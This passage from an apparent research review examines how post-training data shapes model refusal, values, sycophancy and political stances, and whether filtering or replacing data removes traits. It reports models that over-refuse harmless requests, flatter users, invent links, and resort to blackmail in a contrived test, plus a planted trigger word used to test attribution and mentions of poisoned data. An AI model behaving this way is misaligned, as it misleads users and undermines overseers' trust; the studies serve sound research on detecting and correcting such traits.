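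Topic alone does not identify every relevant pair. Bhalla and colleagues removed pairs containing a peculiar type of crude fan fiction, but DPO still made the model somewhat more willing to write it. They found many more examples in the SFT data, and suggest that other DPO pairs strengthened what the model had already learned from those examples.

### Wrong labels and difficult choices

With human preference data, researchers can check whether the most damaging pairs are the ones people find hard to judge. In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on 15,000 pairs from a human preference dataset published by Anthropic. A reward model learns from human choices to score answers, and its scores then guide the training of another model.

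Researchers flipped some labels to favour longer answers (6.56% of the data) or more sycophantic ones (4.17%). They then used an influence function to score each pair by how much it worsened the reward model's performance on a small set of trusted examples. The scores separated flipped labels from the rest with an AUC of 0.8 for length and 0.711 for sycophancy, compared with about 0.6 for methods based on distance or uncertainty. The influence function also found more of the flipped labels than GPT-4o did at the same false positive rate.

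Min and colleagues then applied the method to the original labels and had people check the 100 pairs that it rated most harmful.

| Human verdict on the original label | 100 most harmful pairs | 100 random pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 47 | 13 |
| Correct | 38 | 69 |
| The answers are equally good | 15 | 18 |

Wrong labels were more than three times as common among the flagged pairs, but ties were no more common. The flagged pairs therefore seem to have been harmful because they pushed clearly in the wrong direction, since there should have been more ties if difficult choices did the most damage. But the trusted examples define which direction is wrong. In this test they favoured concise answers, so the method searched for labels that rewarded length. With trusted examples from a different dataset, the AUC for detecting flipped labels fell to 0.620.

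Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025), in *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, propose that preference pairs do the most harm when they contradict the consensus of the training data in a surprising way. Such pairs would have both properties that might make an example influential. The evidence is thin, because removing the worst 10% of pairs raised a reward model's accuracy by only 1.5%, which was not statistically significant.

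Zhang and colleagues, whose study supplied the DPO gradient, divided 5,000 preference pairs into three equal groups by gradient similarity to a validation set and continued DPO on each group separately. The middle group gave the most reliable improvement, while training on the least similar group made the models prefer the wrong answers in the test set. The researchers describe the pairs in that group as uninformative and probably noisy or ambiguous, but these pairs taught the opposite lesson, like those at the bottom of the refusal ranking.

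### An ordinary question with a large effect

A pair can be relevant to refusal even when it doesn't appear to be. In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr examined 200 SFT examples for Llama 3.2 3B, half of them refusals of supposedly harmful requests and half helpful answers to harmless ones. They used attribution to explain changes in a simple formula that predicts when the model refuses, rather than to explain a single answer.

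The formula is a ridge regression, a linear regression that keeps its coefficients small:

W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ XᵀY

X contains the activations of 75 SAE features on a set of test prompts, Y contains the log-probability that the model begins each answer with "I can't", and λ controls how strongly the coefficients shrink. Each entry of W shows how one feature relates to refusal. Habibi and colleagues took one training step on a single example and estimated how W would change. The step can change W by altering how the model represents the test prompts (X) or how likely it is to refuse them (Y).

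One feature responds mainly to requests to characterise religious or ethnic groups. The original model often complied with such requests, so the feature's coefficient predicted compliance. The example that moved the coefficient furthest towards refusal was a question about why someone might be unable to speak English, paired with a refusal. The question contains nothing offensive, so a judge that looks for toxic text would probably not flag it. Habibi and colleagues attribute its effect to the association between language ability and national origin.

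This fits the view that relevance matters most, if relevance is defined by how the model represents a request. But many people would also label this example differently, and the model may well have given the refusal a low probability. A single pair is not enough to tell which of these properties caused the effect.

Examples also affected seemingly unrelated features. Training on a refusal to write a story about killing an animal moved the feature for religious and ethnic groups towards refusal and a feature for copyright requests towards compliance.

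The retraining test gives limited support. Fine-tuning on all 200 examples made the model refuse 97% of harmful prompts, up from 74%, but it also refused so many harmless ones that its overall accuracy fell from 85% to 79.5%. When people used the scores to choose which examples to remove before retraining, accuracy was 84%. That gain is nine more correct answers on 200 test prompts, from a single training run, and the test did not include a comparison with random removal. The formula also predicts refusal poorly. On a mixture of harmful and harmless prompts, it was right 69.6% of the time, compared with 68% for always guessing the more common outcome.

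### When the raters disagree

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing human disagreement directly. In the study, 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rated answers to prompts about gender, with about three raters for each answer. The raters gave different scores in 85.3% of cases. Ali and colleagues then trained seven models with DPO on the toxicity ratings, handling disagreement in five ways.

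| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Every individual rating | −0.242 |
| The average rating of each answer | −0.229 |
| The majority's rating | −0.158 |
| The first rater's rating only | −0.146 |
| Only answers on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement among raters is useful information, since keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting did. The weak result for unanimous ratings could be due to the small amount of data, because raters agreed on only about 15% of the answers.

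Comparing averages with first ratings avoids that problem, since both give one rating per answer. Averaging did much better than using first ratings and almost as well as keeping every rating, even though it removes the disagreement from the training data. The benefit may therefore come from combining several opinions into a more accurate score rather than from showing the model that people disagree.

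The raters' politics and gender also affected the models' tone. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher for emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives' ratings, and models trained on women's ratings were slightly less toxic than those trained on men's. A judge model graded the responses, and these differences in tone do not show what position a model takes on a disputed question. No published study appears to have varied how much raters disagree and then measured the effect on a model's stances.

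## Value rankings: what each stage of post-training changes

*Where Do LLM Values Come From?* tracks 265 values in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 Instruct at five points: after pretraining, SFT on worked reasoning, SFT on ordinary instructions, DPO, and reinforcement learning. Ai2 publishes the model and the data for every stage, so the researchers could compare each change with the training examples that preceded it.

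### From paired choices to a ranking

The researchers used 43,960 queries from a 2025 test by Jifan Zhang and colleagues. Each query requires a model to choose between two values but names neither. For example, a request for a funny eulogy might set playfulness against sensitivity. For every query, Claude 4 Opus wrote 14 sample answers, seven per value, ranging from strongly against the value (0) to strongly for it (6). A judge model compares OLMo's answer with these samples and places it on both scales. The value with the higher position counts as the winner for that query.

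There are 34,980 possible pairs of 265 values, so a typical pair meets only once or twice. To combine the results, the researchers fitted a Bradley-Terry model, which works much like chess ratings. It gives each value i a score sᵢ and looks for the scores that make the observed wins most likely under the formula

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(sⱼ − sᵢ))

A value that scores one point higher than another wins 73% of their contests, and a two-point lead raises this to 88%. Only differences between scores matter, since adding the same number to every score leaves the win rates unchanged. A value can therefore rise because others fell, and the ranking cannot show whether a model came to express all its values more strongly.

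The approach comes from *Brief Explorations in LLM Value Rankings*, which also tested how well a ranking predicts new comparisons. The rankings predicted 88.1% of comparisons correctly for Grok-4 but only 62.4% for o4-mini, compared with 50% for guessing. For some models, then, a single ranking leaves out much of what determines which of two values the model favors.

### Safer after SFT, less safe after DPO

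SFT on instructions and DPO changed OLMo's value ranking the most, followed by SFT on reasoning and then reinforcement learning. Safety-related values ranked low in the base model, which is unsurprising because it only continues text and so complies with harmful requests. Values such as trauma responsiveness and age-appropriateness rose during SFT on instructions, which included examples meant to teach safe behaviour. They fell again during DPO, while values such as luxury, goal orientation and sexual freedom rose, and safety had little priority in the final model.

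The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning changed little because it rewarded OLMo only for answers that a program can check. *Olmo 3* (2025), Ai2's technical report, shows reward curves for mathematics, code and instruction following for the model's reasoning version. The finding therefore doesn't extend to reinforcement learning that rewards answers people like.

*RoleConflictBench* (2025) found a similar change in an older model, OLMo 2, which it tested on situations where two social roles make conflicting demands. The base model put universalism, a concern for everyone's welfare, first in 84% of cases about society and 70% of cases about religion. SFT and later tuning changed its priorities drastically.

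### Refusal as a confounder

Many of the sample answers that strongly favour a value do so by refusing. For instance, an answer that strongly favours intellectual property rights declines to reproduce a protected text. A model that refuses readily will therefore score high on intellectual property even if it gives no weight to authors' rights in other situations.

The researchers gave each value a refusal score, the share of refusals among the sample answers that most favour it. They compared these scores with the value rankings of 12 leading models. Claude models tended to rank high-refusal values near the top, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 ranked them near the bottom. Much of the apparent difference between models across the 265 values may therefore reflect how readily they refuse.

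The researchers then built a second test using queries that Claude 3.7 Sonnet does not refuse and sample answers that contain no refusals. The values with high refusal scores on the original test still tended to move together on the new one, though less strongly. Refusal alone cannot explain this pattern because none of the new sample answers refuse, so a broader disposition towards caution probably changes along with refusal.

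*Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, an earlier short paper on the same model by Sun, Conmy and Engels, attributes most of the change during DPO to fewer refusals. Bhalla and colleagues found that DPO made their four models less likely to refuse both harmful and harmless requests. The apparent loss of safety is therefore partly a loss of unnecessary caution, but a developer could not tell from the value ranking alone how much of each was lost.

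### The objection to attribution

The researchers begin their objection with the case of the user with psychotic beliefs, where the scores did not explain why the model complied despite the pairs that taught refusal. The test prompt may have resembled a compliant example more closely than a refusal, or the model may have learned a general rule to help rather than refuse. A list of top examples is consistent with both explanations, even if removing those examples reduces the behaviour, as it did for harmful compliance in OLMo 2.

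The objection applies more to a short list of top examples than to attribution as a whole. Influence scores have signs, so if effects add up, the sum over a dataset estimates which way the model's values will shift overall. The researchers' alternative uses the same idea, taking the whole dataset and the model before training and trying to predict how the model's values will change. They note that any attribution method implies such a prediction method.

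### Predicting from the average

Let d(m) be the activation difference for example m: accepted minus rejected answer for a DPO pair, and training answer minus the model's own answer for SFT. Let u be a vector for one value, which the researchers extracted from the sample answers. The prediction for that value is

average of d(m) · u over all examples = (average of d(m)) · u

The two sides are equal because a dot product is linear, so averaging the examples' scores is the same as scoring the average example. The result has no meaning by itself, since almost any dataset might align with some component that all the value vectors share. The researchers therefore use it only to rank the values by how much they expect each to change. They also tried gradients in place of activation differences, and vectors from a separate text-embedding model.

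Most predictions were better than chance. For DPO on OLMo 3, Sun, Conmy and Engels report a rank correlation of 0.741 between predicted and actual changes. Activations predicted the changes from DPO better than text embeddings did, but text embeddings were better for SFT. On a dataset of faulty code, embeddings could not predict the change, because the text looks like ordinary programming. Activations gave a moderate correlation there, so they contain information about the code's effect on values that the text embeddings lack.

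A method can achieve a high correlation over 265 values by predicting one broad change correctly. The value vectors overlap heavily, and much of their variation lies along two directions, one from safe to unsafe values and the other from emotion to logic. Predictions from only the main directions were sometimes slightly better than predictions from the full vectors. Bad advice on finance, medicine and sport pointed almost the same way in this space, and the three Llama models trained on it ended up with similar rankings. The method may mostly predict whether refusal will rise or fall, which is still useful because a value's refusal score alone doesn't give the direction of the change.

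### A signal that 1% of the data contains

Running the prediction on 1% of a dataset gave stable results similar to those from the full dataset. The researchers conclude that the values were spread throughout the data.

This rules out the possibility that a few extreme pairs are responsible for the whole average. A random 1% of OLMo 3's 260,000 preference pairs is 2,600 pairs, and the random error in their average is only about 2% of the spread of individual scores. If 100 extreme pairs were responsible for the whole average, a random 1% would contain one of them on average and often none, so the prediction would vary wildly from sample to sample.

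However, this result concerns only the prediction. It shows that the average direction doesn't depend on a few pairs, but a model trained on 1% of the data may change less than one trained on all of it. When the researchers ran DPO on a subset of about 16,000 pairs, OLMo's values changed less than after the full run. Some examples can also have more influence than others even when influence is spread across many. In the career advice that Paulo and colleagues studied, almost any sample caused misalignment, but the most influential fifth still contributed more than the least influential.

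Sycophancy seems to behave the same way. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) cites work by Blank, Ying and colleagues, who found sycophancy spread so widely across a preference dataset that a probe could not filter it out without discarding much of the data. This may also help explain why Rosser and Lee failed to remove a political lean by filtering.

### Halves of a dataset and flipped labels

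If the average matters, removing the examples that shift the model the other way should strengthen the change. When the researchers trained OLMo's SFT model on only the safer half of WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, it became safer than a model trained on the whole collection. Similarly, DPO on the less safe half of a set of preference pairs about helpfulness made the model less safe than DPO on the whole set.

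Keeping only the opposing half produced weaker changes that were harder to predict. Suppose the agreeing half pushes a value up by three units on average and the opposing half pushes it down by one. The full dataset should then push the value up by one unit, and the opposing half alone should push it down by one, but training on the opposing half didn't reliably produce the expected drop. The researchers infer that the strength and coherence of the data matter as well as its average direction, and their method doesn't measure either.

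The researchers also swapped the accepted and rejected answers in the 16,000 pairs, which reversed the sign of the average difference between them but kept its size. Yet the swapped labels changed OLMo's values more, mainly by raising those with high refusal scores, while the original labels had a smaller and less predictable effect. They conclude that it is easier to make the SFT model safer than to undo the safety it has learned.

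This is puzzling because swapping a pair's labels exactly reverses its first DPO update. Any difference must come from later in training or from equal and opposite updates having unequal effects on the model's answers. For example, if the SFT model refused few of the test queries, refusals had more room to increase than to decrease. Comparing refusal rates before and after both runs would show whether this explains the result.

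### Where the prediction failed

The method failed for both of OLMo's SFT stages. The researchers suggest that the model's own answer is a poor reference point when training starts from a base model or changes the model so much that its earlier answers no longer matter. The method also cannot predict how large a change will be. It did not show that the Llama models trained on bad advice would become openly misaligned.

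The method also wrongly predicted that training on a set of preference pairs about harmlessness would make OLMo safer. It predicted this because the accepted answers were safer than the rejected ones, but OLMo became less safe. According to the researchers, even the accepted answers were much less safe than what OLMo would have written.

That explanation is incomplete, since DPO rewards the difference between two answers, not the level of either. A reader raised the same puzzle in a comment on *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3* (Bharadwaj and Kirk, 2026). After DPO, OLMo 3 mentioned less often that it might be taking a test. The commenter argues that DPO should have had the opposite effect if the accepted answers contain more such remarks than the rejected ones. The commenter suggests that the effect may depend on the prompt, or that DPO may reinforce whole answers,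 including everything else that goes with the trait. A reader of the values study offers another possible cause. Other models wrote some of the answers in OLMo's preference data, and this reader suspects that DPO works better on answers close to what the trained model would write.

### Lessons tied to one kind of request

An average over a whole dataset can miss something the model learns in only one context, so Bhalla and colleagues also made predictions for particular types of request. These were less accurate than their predictions for the whole dataset. Each type often makes up only about 0.1% of the data, or some 260 pairs.

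One group of training examples contained pseudo-profound questions about physics, with accepted answers that flattered the user. After DPO, the model praised people who asked such questions, although its scores on general sycophancy tests hardly changed. Another group contained requests for help with sensitive subjects. After DPO, the model added more links to its answers to such requests, and nearly all of the links were invented. A ranking of 265 values would probably not show either change, and removing the dataset's average influence would not eliminate them.

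These narrow lessons were also hard to undo. Bhalla and colleagues tried several remedies, including reward shaping, which subtracts a multiple of a trait's score from the reward:

new reward = old reward − λ × trait score

For the narrow behaviours, the best remedy reduced the problem on average, but the reduction was statistically significant only for the invented links. Broader traits were easier to control. Reward shaping with the sign reversed made a model steadily more playful as λ grew, though its general abilities declined roughly linearly. Reward shaping also restored refusals of harmful requests more consistently than filtering did, because it can teach a model the opposite of an unwanted behaviour, while filtering can only keep the model from learning it.

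Bhalla and colleagues tested whether data of this kind causes such traits. They rewrote the SFT answers to 5% of the prompts to show a trait such as cheerfulness or overconfidence, and added DPO pairs that rewarded the trait for another 5%. This was enough to produce each trait they tried.

### Stances on political topics

*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) measured stances directly by asking Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models 550 questions at many points during training. The questions covered 11 topics, such as immigration and the death penalty. GPT-4o labeled each answer as supporting the topic, opposing it or neutral, and two of the researchers agreed with its labels on 92% of a sample.

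SFT quickly set most of the stances. Training Llama 3 3B on WildChat raised the probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38, and nearly all of the change came in the first 9% of training. Training the same model on Alpaca, a set of model-written instructions, raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15. These shifts matched the training data, in which 72.3% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of the Alpaca examples were supportive. Refusal confounds this study too, because 62% of a sample of WildChat's neutral answers avoided the question and 38% gave a balanced view.

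Bhatia and colleagues found that preference training on two popular datasets then changed stances little in most cases, although one method (SimPO, a variant of DPO) raised support on climate change by 0.27. They attribute the small changes to the data, in which the accepted and rejected answers usually took nearly the same stance and differed in style. This helps to reconcile their study with the one on OLMo 3. Preference training can change how readily a model refuses if the pairs contrast compliance with refusal, without changing its stance on immigration if the paired answers agree about it.

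To test this, the researchers had a model write one supporting and one opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts, then ran DPO twice, once rewarding the supporting answers and once rewarding the opposing ones. The table shows how much the probability of the rewarded stance rose in models that had first been trained on WildChat.

| Topic | Llama 3 3B, support rewarded | Llama 3 3B, opposition rewarded | Qwen 3 4B, support rewarded | Qwen 3 4B, opposition rewarded |
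|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| Immigration | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| Climate change action | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.37 | 0.08 |
| Death penalty | 0.30 | 0.81 | 0.16 | 0.50 |

DPO can therefore change stances a great deal when the two responses in each pair take different stances. As in the flipped-label run on OLMo, the same texts shifted stances more in one direction than in the other. Bhatia and colleagues argue that this happens because DPO strengthens a stance the model already tends to take but moves it only partway towards one it rarely takes. The direction with the larger shift varies with the topic and the model, so the dataset alone does not determine how a stance changes.

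They also tried PPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which a reward model scores the answers and a penalty keeps the new model close to the old one. It left the WildChat models' stances almost unchanged, even with these strongly contrasting pairs. The changes reported after training on Alpaca are much larger but unreliable, because the paper prints identical figures for Llama and Qwen on every topic.

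### Attribution in online reinforcement learning

In online reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own answers, called rollouts. Nautiyal tested whether attribution can find the rollouts that taught a behaviour by planting a known cause in the training of Qwen2.5-1.5B. A short round of supervised fine-tuning first linked the nonsense word "frobnitz" to the reply "QZXBT". Then, during the first 200 of 1,000 reinforcement learning steps, half of the rollouts were eligible for a bonus if they contained "QZXBT".

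The bonus made the planted reply more common. In an earlier, closely matched set of three runs, retraining without the boosted rollouts lowered the reply's rate by 15 to 35 percentage points, while removing the same number of random rollouts changed nothing.

Attribution seemed to work at first. Of the rollouts that gradient methods ranked highest, about 40% were among the boosted ones, compared with 9% expected by chance. But ranking by the length of the gradient alone, with no reference to the behaviour, did about as well. The reason lies in the training algorithm, GRPO, which samples a group of answers to each prompt and computes

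advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

If all four answers in a group earn zero, the group produces no gradient. If one of them gets a bonus of 8, its advantage is 1.73 and each of the others has an advantage of −0.58, so the group does produce a gradient. The bonus therefore made some steps larger, and the methods had only found steps in which the model learned something. Within the early period when the bonus applied, every method performed at about chance. This was partly inevitable, because all the rollouts in a step shared one recorded gradient.

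Nautiyal then computed a separate gradient for each rollout in a new set. The rollout's overall probability under the model identified the planted reply at least as well as any gradient method did. After Nautiyal corrected for this probability, the results depended on the training run. The table gives the AUC, where 0.5 is chance.

| Training run | Direction of the gradient | Length of the gradient |
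|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.486 | 0.726 |
| 2 | 0.624 | 0.524 |
| 3 | 0.629 | 0.737 |

Even a new sample of rollouts from the same model could reverse the conclusion. In the second run, resampling lowered the figure for direction from 0.624 to 0.526, which is not clearly better than chance. A study that reports only one run and one sample could therefore have reached either conclusion.

Scoring single tokens was more promising. In all three runs, the gradient of the planted word was similar to its gradient in the model's real answers (cosines of 0.11 to 0.30). When Nautiyal artificially placed the word at the start of a reply, the similarity disappeared or became negative. But a planted word is much easier to find than a value. A text search for "QZXBT" would have found nearly all the responsible rollouts without any attribution, while an answer may be cautious or playful in every sentence without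 containing any word that identifies the value.

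## Political lean: a stance that filtering did not remove

Bhatia and colleagues found that SFT sets most of a model's political stances early in training. Using a small-scale version of OLMo 3's fine-tuning, Rosser and Lee tested whether removing the SFT examples most strongly linked to a stance would weaken it. For the model's liberal lean, this worked no better than removing examples at random, and the same was true of most other behaviours they tested.

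### Seven behaviours and 25,000 examples

Repeating the full SFT of OLMo 3's reasoning version dozens of times would take too much compute. Rosser and Lee instead started from the mid-trained 7-billion-parameter model and trained a rank-64 adapter on a 1% sample of the SFT data. The sample had about 25,000 examples and kept each data category in its original proportion.

They then looked for behaviours that differed between the mid-trained and the fine-tuned model, partly with SURF, a search tool that Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, built to find unintended behaviours. SURF describes prompts by attributes, such as being in Russian or using formal vocabulary. In each round, a language model typically writes 360 prompts from combinations of up to five attributes, the model under study answers them, and a judge scores each answer from 0 to 100 for the unwanted behaviour.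 The weight of an attribute in the next round is

w(a) = the sum of the scores of the best prompts so far that have attribute a

so the search moves towards the kinds of prompts that bring the behaviour out.

Rosser and Lee chose seven behaviours, three of which concern opinions: a liberal lean, answers friendly to China's government, and both-sides framing ("on the one hand… but on the other hand"). The other four were citing ethical theories such as utilitarianism, telling users their feelings are valid, using bold text, and refusing harmful requests while trying to redirect the user.

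They scored every training example for each behaviour with EK-FAC, activation differences, a probe and a judge model. For each ranking, they removed the top 10% of examples in one round and the top 25% in a second, retraining the adapter from the same starting point each time. As a control, they retrained a model after removing the same number of examples at random.

### Targeted removal against random removal

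Refusal was the only behaviour that targeted removal clearly reduced. The probe and the judge model worked best for reducing refusal, and the probe used much less compute. For the other behaviours, targeted removal generally did no better than random removal and often did worse.

Removing too few examples is a weaker explanation for the result on validating feelings than for the other results. Only about 0.2% of the training examples, or 50 in 25,000, combine "valid" with a word like "feeling" or "concern", and about 300 contain the word "feeling". Removing 2,500 examples was enough to cover all of these, yet the retrained model told users that their feelings were valid as often as before. Unless the scorers missed most of these examples, the model doesn't need to see the phrase in fine-tuning to use it.

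Removing the examples that the probe linked to ethical theories made the model cite such theories much less, but the fine-tuning run had evidently gone badly, because the model also scored like the mid-trained model on every other behaviour. Rosser and Lee note that models with low scores on the behaviours often give fewer usable answers too, so a drop in one behaviour is good evidence that filtering worked only if the other scores don't change.

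For both-sides framing, they also removed the judge's top-ranked examples in steps. The framing became less common as the dataset shrank, but it declined just as fast when they removed examples at random.

### What the positive control rules out

On the mixture of risky financial advice and harmless conversations, filtering with the judge model, the probe or activation differences reduced misalignment far more than random removal did. This positive control rules out a basic fault in the scoring or retraining for those three methods. EK-FAC beat random removal by less than two percentage points, which is about the size of the random error with 800 answers per model. Its failure on the liberal lean therefore adds little evidence.

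However, the control was an easier task because each scorer could remove as many examples as there were harmful ones. Nobody knows how many of the 25,000 SFT examples contribute to a liberal lean, and the share may be far more than a quarter.

The judge model's instructions may also have suited some behaviours better than others. The judge was instructed to ignore an example's topic, look for indirect signals such as deference, hedging and uncritical acceptance, and give most ordinary answers a score of zero. These signals are clearly related to both-sides framing, but much less so to a liberal lean. If most examples did score zero, part of the top 25% was chosen arbitrarily from tied examples.

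### A liberal lean from coding problems

A model can develop a liberal lean without training on political examples. Rosser and Lee fine-tuned one model on only the coding problems in the SFT data and another on only the reasoning and science problems. Both developed the lean and the both-sides framing. Bold text and validation of feelings also appeared, but less strongly, and refusal did not increase.

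Rosser and Lee then took the quarter of the examples that the probe or the judge had linked most strongly to refusal and added them to the coding problems. Refusal returned, and was more common than in the model trained on the full sample without its top 10%. Removing these examples reduces refusal and adding them restores it, which is good evidence that they cause it.

The cause of the lean may be spread over all the data, so that even an answer about sorting a list pushes the model slightly towards liberal answers. The signal in OLMo 3's value rankings was similarly diffuse, since 1% of the data gave much the same prediction as all of it. Alternatively, the mid-trained model may have already learned one or more assistant personas that have a liberal lean along with many other habits. Fine-tuning on any assistant-like answers, including answers about code, would then make the model adopt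 such a persona more consistently. Either explanation might also apply to phantom transfer, in which poisoned data keeps its effect after filtering.

### Taught or elicited

On the second account, SFT elicits the lean rather than teaching it. The model could already express the lean before fine-tuning, so it did not learn it from the fine-tuning examples, and SFT only makes it express the lean more often.

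A mid-trained model often fails to answer the question, so part of any measured change in stance may come from the model starting to answer at all. By Rosser and Lee's measure, the mid-trained model gave a usable assistant answer 14.5% of the time, compared with 49% for their fine-tuned model and 98% for the reasoning model that Ai2 published after full SFT.

To reduce this problem, they began the mid-trained model's reasoning with "Okay, ", its most common opening when it behaves like an assistant. In a separate check, they counted only the usable answers. The table shows the results alongside those from the earlier tests.

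| Behaviour | Training on coding problems only | Mid-trained model after "Okay, " or with only usable answers | Removing the top-scored examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal lean, China-friendly answers, both-sides framing, ethical theories | Appears | Most or all of the gap to the fine-tuned model closes | Generally no better than random |
| Bold text | Appears, but weaker | A gap remains | Generally no better than random |
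| Validating feelings | Appears, but weaker | A gap remains | Generally no better than random |
| Refusing and redirecting | No increase | A gap remains, with no increase after "Okay, " | Works |

In another test, Rosser and Lee took answers in which Ai2's published model showed one of the behaviours and cut them off just before the behaviour appeared. They then had both that model and the mid-trained one continue the answers. The mid-trained model also showed most of the behaviours. Rosser and Lee conclude that only refusal and validating feelings were truly taught.

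This test probably overstates how much behaviours are elicited, because the mid-trained model is given half an answer from the published model, and that half may itself lead into the behaviour. For example, after a paragraph of arguments for a tax, almost any language model is likely to continue with the arguments against it. The test shows that the mid-trained model can produce the behaviour, but not how often it would do so without the half-answer.

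The distinction also doesn't fully predict what a filter can remove. This evidence suggests that the model learned to validate feelings from the training examples, but filtering them didn't remove the behaviour. The model may learn it from a sympathetic tone in many examples. The first explanation would then be right for this behaviour, even if the second is right for the political lean.

The mid-training data makes the persona account plausible. According to *Olmo 3*, Ai2 included instruction data and worked reasoning at this stage to prepare the model for later training. Some of it came from the SFT data of an earlier model, Tülu 3, and Rosser and Lee say that OLMo 3's SFT data also drew on that data. Ai2 left out the markers that separate the turns of a conversation, because models trained with them at this stage reproduced them in their answers. Those models' accuracy on a set of school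 mathematics problems fell from 49% to zero. The mid-trained model had therefore seen many assistant answers as plain text, without the markers that usually signal when to write one. That would fit a model that has learned an assistant's character but adopts it only some of the time.

### Starting before mid-training

If the persona comes from mid-training, the stances should be easier to filter in a model that skipped mid-training. Rosser and Lee repeated part of the experiment from the checkpoint before mid-training. That model gave a usable answer only 0.6% of the time, and starting its answers with "Okay, " made no difference. After four times as much fine-tuning as the mid-trained model had needed, it acted as a coherent assistant and showed mostly the same behaviours.

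They repeated the removal test for both-sides framing and validating feelings, but not for the liberal lean. Filtering worked somewhat better than before, especially when they removed 10% for validating feelings, but still less well than they had expected. Training only on coding problems also left a larger gap to the fully fine-tuned model than it had after mid-training.

Both differences are in the direction the persona account predicts. But the behaviours still appeared without mid-training, so they don't require it. Either the SFT data can produce them through a signal spread over many examples, or pretraining on web text had already given the model some idea of how a chatbot talks. Both explanations may be partly right. These runs are also hard to compare with the earlier ones because their fine-tuning was longer.

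### Limits of the reduced experiment

A 1% sample gives the model far fewer chances to learn something new than the full SFT data does. Examples in the full run could teach a stance that the reduced run only elicited, and filtering them might then have more effect. Training only an adapter may also favor eliciting stances over teaching them, because a low-rank correction may be better at strengthening what a model can already do than at adding to it.

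The measurements are also imprecise. Rosser and Lee scored 100 answers per behaviour, so a rate near 50% has a standard error of five percentage points. The experiment is therefore good evidence against a large advantage for targeted removal, but it could have missed a small one.

In the most surprising result, Rosser and Lee deleted the asterisks that mark bold text from the training data, and the retrained model used bold in as many answers as before. A reader who tried a quick replication with Claude's help found that removing the bold from the right examples did reduce the model's use of it. The reader thought the original test had changed only the coding data, but Rosser and Lee describe removing all the bold marks.

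The reader also could not reproduce the starting point. In the original experiment, fine-tuning raised the share of answers with bold text from 29% to 96%, but the reader measured 69% before any fine-tuning, using prompts in chat format. The two tests may have used different questions. If the 69% figure is right, the model already used bold text in most answers, which supports the idea that fine-tuning elicits it. But the edited data worked, which suggests that changing examples can be effective even for a behaviour that is already largely present.

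### Replacing answers instead of removing them

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had the same difficulty with Gemini. *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (Google DeepMind, 2026) traces most of the model's safety-relevant properties to the combination of pretraining and SFT rather than to later stages such as reinforcement learning. Even so, filtering the SFT data often worked poorly. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?* (Google DeepMind, 2026) tests possible reasons using three traits: expressing negative emotion after repeated criticism, doubting that the year is really 2026, and resorting to blackmail in a contrived scenario.

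The team trained the base version of Gemini 3 Flash in several runs on the same 10,000 prompts from OLMo 3's SFT data, changing only which model had written the answers. The trained model expressed doubt about the date and resorted to blackmail when the answers came from Gemini 3.1 Pro. It largely did neither when trained on the answers Ai2 had used, which came from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. The difference must therefore come from the answers. Negative emotion hardly depended on which model wrote them.

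The researchers then changed the answers to particular groups of prompts. For doubts about the date, they picked the 734 prompts where either set of answers mentioned a date. For blackmail, they picked the 540 where either set contained role play.

| Training data | Trait in the trained model |
|---|---|
| Gemini answers throughout | Present |
| Gemini answers, but OLMo data's answers for the selected prompts | Absent |
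| OLMo data's answers, but Gemini answers for the selected prompts | Present |
| Gemini answers, with the selected prompts removed | Almost unchanged |

Replacing the answers to the same 5 to 7% of the prompts can therefore control a trait, even though deleting those examples can have almost no effect. After deletion, the model still learns the trait from the remaining Gemini answers. Replacement answers give it something different to learn. Similarly, in the refusal data for OLMo 2, swapping the labels of preference pairs had a larger effect than removing the pairs.

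Google DeepMind concludes that most attribution methods suit behaviours that depend on a few examples, because they estimate the effect of removing a small amount of data. When any sufficiently large part of the data can produce the behaviour, removing a few examples changes nothing. The methods then correctly give low scores, but those scores do not help the developer.

None of the three traits is a political stance, but the experiment suggests a better test of the liberal lean. A researcher could replace the answers to political questions with balanced ones from another model instead of deleting them. Rosser and Lee's formatting test may show the limits of replacement. Deleting asterisks changes only one feature of an answer's style, while Google DeepMind replaced whole answers, including every habit of the model that wrote them.

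### Behaviours with a small, identifiable source

Some unwanted behaviours do come from a few hundred examples. Murray and colleagues found several in Tülu 3. For example, if asked when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, the model may reply that he did not invent it. About 250 training examples correctly reject false premises in questions phrased the same way, such as when James Watt invented the airplane. The model had learned to reject questions with this phrasing, even when the premise is true.

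Retraining without these 250 examples made the model reject fewer true claims, which confirmed that they caused mistaken rejections. Adding questions of the same form with true premises also reduced these rejections. Every model still rejected more than 90% of the false claims. The 250 examples belong to a set of about 11,000 that teach the model to contradict users when appropriate. Leaving out the whole set lowered the rate of mistaken rejections further, so many other examples also contributed somewhat, even to this narrow behaviour.

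Murray and colleagues trace such behaviours with TURF, a tool that needs no gradients. A language model describes each training prompt and each training answer by ten attributes. TURF takes the attribute most responsible for the unwanted answer, finds the 1,000 most similar attributes among the training answers, and counts the kinds of prompts those answers belong to. For Tülu 3's tendency to write unrequested code, 831 of the 1,000 matches came from answers to prompts in elaborate, formal language. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in the training data, and 85% of those uses are in a single coding dataset.

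In another case, 220 of 940,000 examples taught Tülu 3 that Ai2 had made it, and the model then sometimes attributed other companies' models to Ai2 too.

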